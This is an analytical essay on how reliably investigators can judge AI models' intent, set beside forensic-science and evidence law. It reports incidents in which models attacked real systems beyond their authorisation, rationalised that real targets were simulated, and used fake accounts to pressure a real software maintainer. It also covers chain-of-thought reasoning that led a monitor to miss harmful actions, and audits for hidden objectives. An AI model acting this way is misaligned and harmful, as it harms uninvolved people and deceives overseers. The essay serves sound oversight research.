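After one sign that the surroundings are real, the odds that they are simulated are still about 50 to 1, and a careful reasoner would conclude that they are simulated. After seven signs the odds are 99 to 128, and a careful reasoner would no longer do so. Mythos 5 saw far more than seven, but the signs were not independent, because a good replica of the internet would produce many of them at once. Anthropic's better evidence of carelessness is that Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real.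 An unreleased research model in another incident used roughly 50,000 tokens on that question and still got the wrong answer.

Anthropic also found no attempt at concealment in the four incidents, which is evidence against the models knowingly working against the company. It doesn't help distinguish an honest mistake from indifference, because a model would have nothing to hide if it believed it was in a simulation or if it didn't care.

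The company also searched for further incidents. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four incidents now known. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found all four and nothing else as serious. Four known incidents make a small test, and by PCAST's calculation, a search that finds all four could still miss as many as 53 percent of such incidents.

Anthropic's tools for reading activations gave weaker evidence. One produces sentences describing a model's internal state. Those sentences described the surroundings as real at 44 of the 234 points where Mythos 5 called them simulated in its reasoning. The tool's output can include fabrications, and Anthropic treats the result as inconclusive.

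Anthropic also compared two groups of answers from the research model. The tool found signs of rationalisation in 10 of 210 answers in which the model wrote that it would not attack a real target but carried on anyway, and no reliable signs in answers where it stopped. If the second group was only the 15 remaining answers to the same question, the comparison shows little, because there would be a 48 percent chance of finding no signs among 15 answers even if they were equally common in both groups.

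### Questioning the model afterwards

Investigators can cut off a transcript at any point, insert a question and record the model's reply, and they can repeat this hundreds of times. But the answers depend on how they ask. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm 13 percent of the time in ordinary replies and 27 percent of the time when they told it that its operators would not read the answer.

Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. When asked whether it had authorisation, it said yes in 75 percent of replies. Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's systems, and the model conceded every time that the authorisation did not cover them. Anthropic also suggested to the research model that it had accepted signs of a simulation and explained away signs of reality, and asked whether that was biased.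 The model likewise agreed, at least in part, in every reply.

These questions contain the accusation, so their wording may itself lead a model to agree. Cooney and colleagues had found that an ordinary Llama model sometimes admitted to hidden objectives it didn't have. Anthropic gave two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the transcripts of these incidents as if they were the models' own, and both admitted bias nearly every time. Because a different model had produced the transcripts, they could not have been recalling a motive. They were interpreting the transcripts, perhaps well, but without any special knowledge. To learn how often models confess to a bias that isn't there, investigators would have to ask the same question about transcripts in which the reasoning was sound.

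Investigators can learn more from a model's contradictions than from its confessions. When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of real harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56 percent of cases it switched to saying that everything was certainly simulated, and it stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7 percent. Unless the question changed what the model believed, at least one of two contradictory answers must misreport that belief.

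### Changing one fact

A counterfactual replay, such as the one with the missing file, doesn't depend on the model's account of itself. In 2026 investigators started their replays shortly before a harmful act and ran them many times, with another model imitating the outside world.

Opus 4.7 gave the clearest result. The table shows how often it acted against the real company in replays.

| What Anthropic added | Replays with action against the company |
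|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| A notice that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A firm note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Anthropic infers that the model's behaviour depended on whether it thought it had permission, and not on whether it thought the company was real. The claim about permission is the less secure of the two. A notice forbidding access is an order as well as information, so the model may have obeyed it without changing any of its beliefs. A better test would use a neutral fact that implied a lack of permission, such as a statement that the company had never heard of the exercise.

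In replays with Mythos 5, Anthropic added signs that the internet was real just before the model committed to its plan. The share of replays in which the model reasoned that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but it still went ahead in roughly 45 percent, about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from following that plan, and in 22 percent of those replays it looked for a simulated alternative.

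Indifference to harm would explain this, but so would momentum, a tendency to continue whatever the model was already doing in the transcript. Anthropic tested for momentum by inserting a reminder of which systems the task covered. The model stopped 90 percent of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40 percent of the time when it had taken three more turns since reading it.

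A replay can also show that an investigator has judged a model too favourably. The research model broke off its attack when it recognised the name of a real company, and an investigator with only the transcript would probably have concluded that it stopped for moral reasons. When Anthropic reran that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of replays. It never did so when the company's name was fictional, so the real name evidently made some difference, but the restraint in the original episode was mostly luck. If the model had the same independent chance of stopping in each further stretch of ten actions, it would have stopped within 100 actions 43 percent of the time. If the outcomes of those stretches were closely related, it might have continued indefinitely, and Anthropic doesn't know which assumption is right.

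The momentum effect gives replay a false positive rate. Nobody has measured the relevant rates, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose investigators conclude that a model was indifferent to harm whenever it carries on after learning that its target is real. If 90 percent of indifferent models carry on, and momentum makes 30 percent of honestly mistaken models do the same, then *S*/*F* is 3, and the finding raises a 50 percent suspicion of indifference to 75 percent. If momentum affected only 5 percent of honestly mistaken models, *S*/*F* would be 18 and the suspicion would rise to 95 percent.

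### Two accounts of the British incident

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave models internet access during a security exercise. One of them, Mythos 5, tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who had no connection to the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted. In August the institute withheld judgement on motive, and its researchers were not yet sure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action", according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

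Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) returned to the question in October, in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*. An agent on a long task periodically condenses its history into a summary and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before a key step, replaced wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated, and inserted up to 16 statements that the maintainer was real and unrelated to the exercise, or that the internet was real. Then they either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it about the situation.

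With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to say more often than not that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it kept attacking. With all 16 additions, it kept attacking in all 25 replays, which gives a lower bound of 89 percent on the true rate under PCAST's convention. That bound applies only to continuations of this episode, because all 25 replays began from the same point in one transcript.

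This is strong evidence against the simplest defence, that Mythos 5 attacked only because it took the maintainer for a simulated character. The model was evidently reading the edited summary, although facts about who would suffer did not deter it as an order did. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 replays.

Momentum is still a possible explanation, because the model had already chosen its approach. It might also explain why a plain statement of fact stopped Mythos 5 in Anthropic's replays but not in AISI's. Anthropic put the statement in the latest output the model had read, while AISI put it in a summary that became less recent as the model worked.

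The gap between models' answers and their actions also depends on the question. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked under conditions in which they answered that an attack would harm a real person. When the researchers asked instead whether the maintainer was real, only three models showed a clear gap.

Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that it reached whichever conclusion let it finish the task. They listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for believing the maintainer was simulated. One was that the year was 2026, even though it really was 2026. All the bad arguments favoured the convenient conclusion. Mythos 5 used such arguments more than any other model tested, including less capable ones, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

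However, the maintainer was real, so the convenient conclusion was also false, and a model that was merely bad at this kind of judgement would make the same mistake. Researchers could separate the two explanations by building a case in which the model can finish its task only if the target is real. If the model then made bad arguments that the target was real, convenience would be the cause.

The institute also ran 100 simulated scenarios to test whether the incident was a one-off. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs and Opus 5 in 1 percent. Opus 5's stated reasons for holding back were mostly that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while Mythos 5's were mostly practical obstacles.

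Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5. The company called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities to Pressure a GitHub Maintainer* (2026). That description is easier to defend than any claim about what the model believed. The fake accounts are a good candidate for strategic deception because they are useful only if they change what the maintainer thinks. Mythos 5 may instead have seen the maintainer as a character in a game and the accounts as a legitimate move, like a bluff in poker. AISI's replays weaken this explanation, because the model carried on when its summary said the maintainer was a real person.

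The two investigations support each other less than independent ones would, because the teams shared and discussed their findings. Replay evidence is also weaker when a model recognises that it is being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about whether test recognition or better training explains the improvement in newer models.

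### What investigators already know

In Dror's 2006 experiment, a misleading story was enough to make most of the fingerprint examiners abandon their own earlier matches. People who investigate an AI incident know much more than those examiners did, including that something went wrong, which model did it and often what their colleagues think. Knowing about the damage may lead them to read recklessness into ordinary reasoning, and they may come to believe that a model's world is a simulation after reading 1,800 steps in which the model describes it that way.

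Anthropic measured the second effect by running one of its automated monitors, a language model that reads transcripts after the event, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1 percent of the actions when it could read the chain of thought and about 50 percent when it could not. That reasoning had persuaded the monitor that no real harm was being done, much as it had persuaded Anthropic's staff in July.

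Fingerprint laboratories can withhold a detective's theory from the examiner because it has no bearing on whether two prints match. Investigators can't ignore an AI model's reasoning in the same way, because it is relevant to what the model intended. They could record a verdict based on the model's actions alone, then read the reasoning, record a second verdict, and publish both with the reason for any change.

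Investigators' loyalties may also affect their findings. A developer might prefer "honest mistake" to "misconduct", although Anthropic's second finding was harsher than its first. AISI was investigating an exercise it had designed, and it has acknowledged that its own choices partly enabled the behaviour. Both organisations used Claude models to classify most of the replays and answers. Anthropic could not check all of those classifications by hand, and a Claude model might share the blind spots of the Claude model it is judging.

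Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, argue that what an investigator can conclude depends first on access. A regulator who sees only a system's inputs and outputs can support weaker findings than a customer with the logs, or a developer with the model's internals and training data. A provider may also update a model without announcing it, and outsiders can then no longer replay what the original version did. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list standards of evidence and the reporting of uncertainty among the field's unsolved problems.

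### Blind audits

The nearest thing to a black-box study of investigators is the blind auditing exercise. The organisers plant a goal in a model, and teams who don't know the goal try to identify it. The organisers can then check each team's answer.

In the best-known exercise, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue high ratings from the automated scorers used in training, even where those scorers were known to be mistaken. Three of four teams discovered this objective. The fourth, which could converse with the model but had no access to its internals or training data, did not. One failure in four is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 75 percent, and all four teams examined the same model.

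*AuditBench* (2026) increased the number of cases to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it denies when asked, and used an AI agent as the investigator. The agent's success depended heavily on how the developers had planted the behaviour. Some tools that worked well on their own helped little when the agent had to decide how to use them, which is a reason to test whole investigations as well as single techniques.

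Neither exercise can show how often investigators accuse an innocent model, because every model had something to find. The closed-set firearms tests have the same weakness. The exercises also differ from an incident inquiry, because finding a standing goal in a model doesn't establish why it took one particular action. Mythos 5 may have had no hidden goal.

### A test of the investigators

The 2026 assessments do best on two of the nine criteria: realism (criterion 2), since they concern real incidents, and repeated samples (criterion 7), since investigators can easily replay the incidents. They fail on ground truth (criterion 3) because no independent record shows what the models believed. They also cover few unrelated subjects (criterion 4), have no matched set of honestly mistaken models (criterion 5) and give no error rates for their findings about motive (criterion 6). The investigators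 chose many of their methods after seeing the incident (criterion 1). Blind audits provide ground truth, as far as anyone can verify a planted goal, but still do not measure the false positive rate.

Findings about an AI system's intent therefore lack foundational validity. A replay can still support a narrower finding that doesn't involve motive. For example, Mythos 5 kept attacking after its summary described the maintainer as a real person. Other researchers could check this experimental result if they had access to the model and the transcript.

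A proper test would use three kinds of agent that all commit the same harmful act. Some would believe their target was a simulation and would stop if they learned otherwise. Others would know it was real and not care, and a third group would be hiding a goal of their own. Researchers would have to confirm these differences in advance, using evidence the investigators never see. Separate teams would then receive the transcripts, the models and a deadline. If they examined 60 unrelated agents that had made honest mistakes and accused none of them of anything worse, they could claim a false accusation rate below 5 percent.

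## Who should do the testing, and what the law requires

PCAST wanted a science agency with no stake in the outcome to judge whether forensic methods are valid. Crime laboratories and prosecutors have past convictions to defend, the makers of detectors have a product to sell, and AI companies want to show that their models are safe. American courts can refuse evidence from an untested detector, and the European Union bans some emotion-recognition systems. But outside court, neither American nor EU law generally requires an independent study of a detector's error rates before anyone uses it.

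### What became of PCAST's proposal

PCAST chose NIST for the work because NIST specialises in measurement and doesn't prosecute cases. Each year, NIST would report on whether the main forensic methods were clearly defined, whether studies had established their validity and how accurate they were. PCAST asked for $4 million for these evaluations and $10 million for research. In 2009, the National Research Council had wanted a new, independent institute of forensic science, but Congress never created one.

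The annual reports never appeared. In 2017 the Justice Department let a national commission on forensic science expire, and NIST then reviewed a few methods one at a time. Its final report on bite marks came out in 2023, seven years after PCAST reached much the same conclusion. NIST's reviews have no legal force, so a laboratory or court can ignore them.

People with a stake in the result can still do good research. FBI scientists found that 11 percent of the bureau's hair matches in their sample were wrong. But people with a stake can also withhold data, as the FBI did when Khan and Carriquiry asked for the firearms results.

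NIST already tests one kind of AI in the way PCAST had in mind. Developers of face recognition software submit their programs, and NIST runs them on images the developers haven't seen and publishes the error rates. For a 2019 report, it tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers and found that false positive rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to 100. NIST could test emotion readers and lie detectors in the same way, but collecting the cases would be much harder. Government files identify the person in a passport photograph, but they don't record what someone felt or whether they were lying.

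### Daubert and Rule 702

For most of the twentieth century, American courts admitted scientific evidence only if the method had gained general acceptance in its field. The rule came from *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which a man accused of murder wanted the jury to hear that he had passed a lie detector test based on his blood pressure. The court refused because the test had not gained general acceptance among physiologists and psychologists. Some states still use this rule. Its weakness is that the answer depends on which experts the judge asks. Bite-mark examiners accept bite-mark comparison, so a judge who asks only them will conclude that it is generally accepted.

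In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court told federal judges to examine an expert's method themselves. It suggested that they consider

- whether anyone can test the method, and has done so
- whether other scientists have reviewed the work and journals have published it
- the known or potential error rate
- whether standards control how people apply the method
- whether the relevant scientists generally accept it.

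These factors are a guide, so a judge may admit a method even if nobody has measured its error rate. In 1999 the court extended the judge's duty to experts with technical or other specialised knowledge. That weakens the prosecutors' argument that forensic examiners can avoid scrutiny by not calling their work science.

Rule 702 has required reliable methods since 2000, but many judges left doubts about reliability for the jury to weigh. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, gives this as a reason for the amendment that took effect in December 2023. The side that calls an expert must now show the judge that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. Under the official note to the amendment, judges should, where possible, receive an estimate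 of a forensic method's error rate.

"More likely than not" describes how sure the judge must be that the method is reliable. It doesn't mean the method only has to be right more than half the time, though the rule sets no maximum error rate.

### How judges responded to the critical reports

Most judges kept admitting forensic comparisons after the 2009 and 2016 reports. They often cited earlier rulings that admitted the same method, or they left its weaknesses to cross-examination. Relying on precedent favours old methods over new ones, because a method that courts accepted before anyone tested it has decades of rulings to support it.

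Some judges let examiners testify but limited their conclusions. In 2023 Maryland's highest court ruled by four votes to three, in *Abruquah v. State*, that a firearms examiner should not have told the jury that bullets came from the defendant's gun. The studies could support testimony that the marks were consistent with that gun, but not an unqualified match. Such limits prevent the worst overstatement, but jurors who hear only that marks are "consistent" still don't know how often marks from other guns would be consistent too.

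Courts can take decades to correct a mistake. A Texas jury convicted Steven Chaney of murder in 1987 after a dentist testified that there was a one in a million chance that someone else had made a bite mark. The state's highest criminal court declared him innocent in 2018.

### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 covers experts, including those who rely on AI, but it doesn't clearly apply when someone presents a program's output without an expert. No rule squarely stops a police officer, for example, from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty, according to Vanderbilt law professor Jeffrey Bellin (abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026).

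In May 2025 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) recommended seeking public comment on a new Rule 707 meant to close this gap. Its parent committee agreed on 10 June, as Bloomberg Government's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule* (2025) reported, and the judiciary published the draft in August. The text in the January 2026 hearing packet would hold "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert to the same four requirements as expert testimony, if a witness who said the same thing would have to meet them. The draft exempted the output of simple scientific instruments.

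The committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to its May 2026 agenda book. Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. A few thought a rule was premature, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that courts were already seeing AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. The American College of Trial Lawyers also supported the rule, arguing that without it a party could use AI to bypass the safeguards that apply to human experts.

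Critics also feared that the rule would encourage parties to do without experts. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, answered that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. She is right that the rule would have added a requirement where none clearly exists. But LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* asks whether anyone can properly challenge AI evidence at trial without an expert to cross-examine.

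On 7 May 2026, the committee revised the draft to cover "artificial intelligence" and to require advance notice to the other side. The party offering the evidence would ordinarily have to have an expert explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

The draft note also says that a judge should usually find a system unreliable if nobody can explain how it works. An expert could overcome that presumption by describing how the system learned and showing, for example through validation studies, that its error rate is low. This is similar to PCAST's treatment of subjective methods. The note tells judges to ask whether the training data represent the relevant population, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, and whether independent evaluators and the other side have access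 to it. These questions overlap with criteria 2 and 8 of the nine criteria for a sound test.

The note is weaker on how to count errors. "A low rate of error" could mean a low share of wrong answers overall, a measure that made the voice stress programs in the Oklahoma jail look better than they were. The note would be better if it specified the false positive rate and the sensitivity separately, with their margins of error.

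The committee decided not to publish the revised rule for comment. It wanted technology experts to examine the draft first and advise on whether any rule was needed. The parent committee's September 2026 report listed Rule 707 only as still under consideration.

The committee met again in Boston on 15 October. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the opening panel, which was about deepfakes (fabricated recordings that can pass as real). Shira Anderson of OpenAI told the committee she did not believe a scientific method for detecting AI images would exist in the future. Under a separate draft rule, if one side produced evidence that a recording was fabricated, the other side would have to show that the recording was more likely than not authentic.

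The committee is cautious partly because judges have reported few such disputes. Of 931 federal judges who answered a survey, only 15 had seen anyone challenge a recording as a deepfake. But judges couldn't report fabrications that nobody noticed. Brinsa describes a federal indictment in Texas that rested on fabricated audiovisual material, though nobody has established that AI produced it. The fabrication came out in open court only when the informant who supplied the material was sentenced.

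Rule 707 is not in force. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Bellin suggests extending the hearsay rule instead. Witnesses generally can't repeat what another person told them outside court, and he would apply the same restriction to an AI system's output. The committee doubts that hearsay law fits, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program.

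### Lie detectors in court

Rule 707 would make little difference to most lie detection evidence, because the side offering it usually calls an expert. American courts generally exclude polygraph results, though some federal courts no longer have an absolute ban. New Mexico is the main exception and admits them under conditions. Some other states allow them if both sides agree in advance, which is how the New Jersey jury heard about Emmanuel Mervilus's failed test.

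In *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), an airman wanted to tell his court-martial that he had passed a polygraph test. Military law banned all such evidence, and the Supreme Court upheld the ban because scientists did not agree that the polygraph was reliable. Four justices added that deciding who is telling the truth is the jury's job, which might be a reason for a judge to exclude even an accurate lie detector.

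The closest federal precedent for AI lie detection may be *United States v. Semrau* (2012), which concerned brain scans. Lorne Semrau, a psychologist accused of health care fraud, hired a company that claimed to detect lies from blood flow in the brain. The scan indicated that he was lying on one set of questions. The company blamed fatigue and scanned him again, and he passed. An appeals court upheld the trial court's decision to exclude the evidence, partly because nobody knew the method's error rate outside the laboratory. The same objection applies to EyeDetect, AVATAR and the video classifiers. Even so, a New Mexico court admitted an EyeDetect result in 2018.

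These rules don't stop police from using a detector to decide whom to question. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from using lie detectors. The act's definition of a lie detector includes voice stress analysers and any similar device whose results are used to judge honesty, so it would probably cover AI tools sold for that purpose. The act exempts government employers, so it would not restrict the Pentagon's planned system.

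### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, the ban covers only systems that use biometric data, such as faces, voices or typing patterns, and it applies to job applicants as well as employees. A call centre therefore can't use software to track its staff's emotions from their voices, but the ban doesn't stop it from analysing customers. The ban also doesn't cover software that judges mood only from the words of an email.

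The act's preamble gives a scientific reason for the ban. It lists the main shortcomings of emotion recognition as "limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability". These are much the same problems that Barrett and colleagues found in the research on facial expressions. But the exceptions are harder to justify on this ground, because software that can't identify fear in an office can't do so any better when the purpose is safety. (Systems that detect tiredness in drivers or pilots don't need the exception, since the act doesn't count tiredness or pain as an emotion.)

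The act allows other emotion-recognition systems but classes them as high-risk. It does the same for AI systems that police, immigration or border authorities use "as polygraphs or similar tools".

| Use | Treatment | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Banned, with medical and safety exceptions | Since 2 February 2025 |
| Emotion recognition elsewhere | High-risk | Originally 2 August 2026; postponed to 2 December 2027 |
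| Polygraph-like tools for police and border authorities | High-risk | Originally 2 August 2026; postponed to 2 December 2027 |

The later date applies because the European Parliament and member states agreed in May 2026 to postpone the high-risk requirements. Companies that break the ban already face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Once the high-risk requirements apply, a provider will have to use suitable data, test the system, achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and state that level in the instructions. The act doesn't define an appropriate level for a lie detector or require separate error rates for liars and honest people. The provider of a polygraph-like tool can generally certify its own compliance, but an outside body may have to check a tool that also counts as emotion recognition, a category that includes inferring intentions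 from biometric data. Police and border authorities will register their systems in a non-public part of the EU database. Systems used only for national security are exempt from the act.

Outsiders have found it hard to get evidence about such tools. Patrick Breyer, a member of the European Parliament, sued for documents about iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded lie detector for border checks. In 2021 an EU court granted him partial access to some of the documents but held that much of the rest could be withheld to protect the developers' commercial interests.

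### Who checks what AI developers say

No judge decides whether the evidence is good enough to present when a company tells the public that its model isn't deceptive. A California law signed in 2025 forbids developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks. Developers can be punished for false claims, but the law doesn't require them to measure a lie detector's error rates before relying on it. The EU's voluntary code of practice for the most advanced models asks companies to use independent evaluators, with some exceptions.

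Developers do most of the testing themselves. Anthropic, for example, investigated its own models' security incidents and decided which evidence to publish, so outsiders can't tell what a different team would have concluded from the full record.

The UK's AI Security Institute is closer to the agency PCAST wanted, because it is a government body and doesn't sell models. But it isn't always disinterested, since Mythos 5's attack on a software project took place in one of the institute's own exercises.

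METR, a nonprofit in California, reviews developers' claims about risk. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot it ran in early 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chain of thought. METR said that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

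An outside reviewer with this kind of access can publicly disagree with a developer. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an Anthropic report on the risks of automating AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the report relied on a staff survey whose sample size and framing made it weak evidence.

### What METR could publish about Anthropic

METR's best-documented recent case of restricted evidence concerns how fast Anthropic's models are improving, not whether they lie. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the METR team spent eleven weeks at the company, working roughly the hours of two or three full-time employees. It interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

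METR estimated that the models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. Readers can't check how it reached that judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and say where it had relied on redacted material. But much of that material had several plausible interpretations, and a second group's reading is most useful in such cases.

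METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows what outside access can add. Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version was less certain and called it plausible that the overall factor exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. It agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models were low but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Someone who had read only the public report would have had less reason to suspect this.

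### Outside auditors and the case for replication

A developer can also hire outside auditors, though audits vary in how much they test. An audit that only checks whether a company follows its written procedures is like the accreditation of a crime laboratory, which PCAST did not accept as a substitute for measured error rates. To test a lie detector, auditors would need their own test cases, access to the model and the right to publish a bad result. Their independence also depends on who pays them and who can dismiss them. METR has contributed to a standard on the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations, according to its November 2025 progress report.

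Developers have real reasons for secrecy. Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers", which is a commercial concern and, if faster progress is dangerous, also a safety concern. Internal transcripts may contain customers' data or unpatched security flaws. Publishing every test case would also let developers train future models on the answers.

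Replication is still worthwhile because a single team can miss its own mistakes. Cooney and colleagues had to rebuild Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe to discover that its threshold was wrong, and they could do so because the method, code and language model were all available. Outsiders can't do the same for the leading closed models, whose owners don't give the public access to internal activations. If a company announced that a probe had found no deception in such a model, readers would have to trust the company's threshold, labels and arithmetic.

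The company could keep much of the secrecy if two outside groups tested the detector on its premises. The company would fix the probe and its threshold in advance, and each group would bring cases the company had not seen. Observers would check that every score came from the right reply, since the audit study showed how easily a dishonest developer could substitute another. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic suggest this is practical. The groups could then publish the number of cases, the errors of each kind and how they established the right answers. A count of false alarms among 30,000 honest replies would reveal very little about how to train a more capable model.
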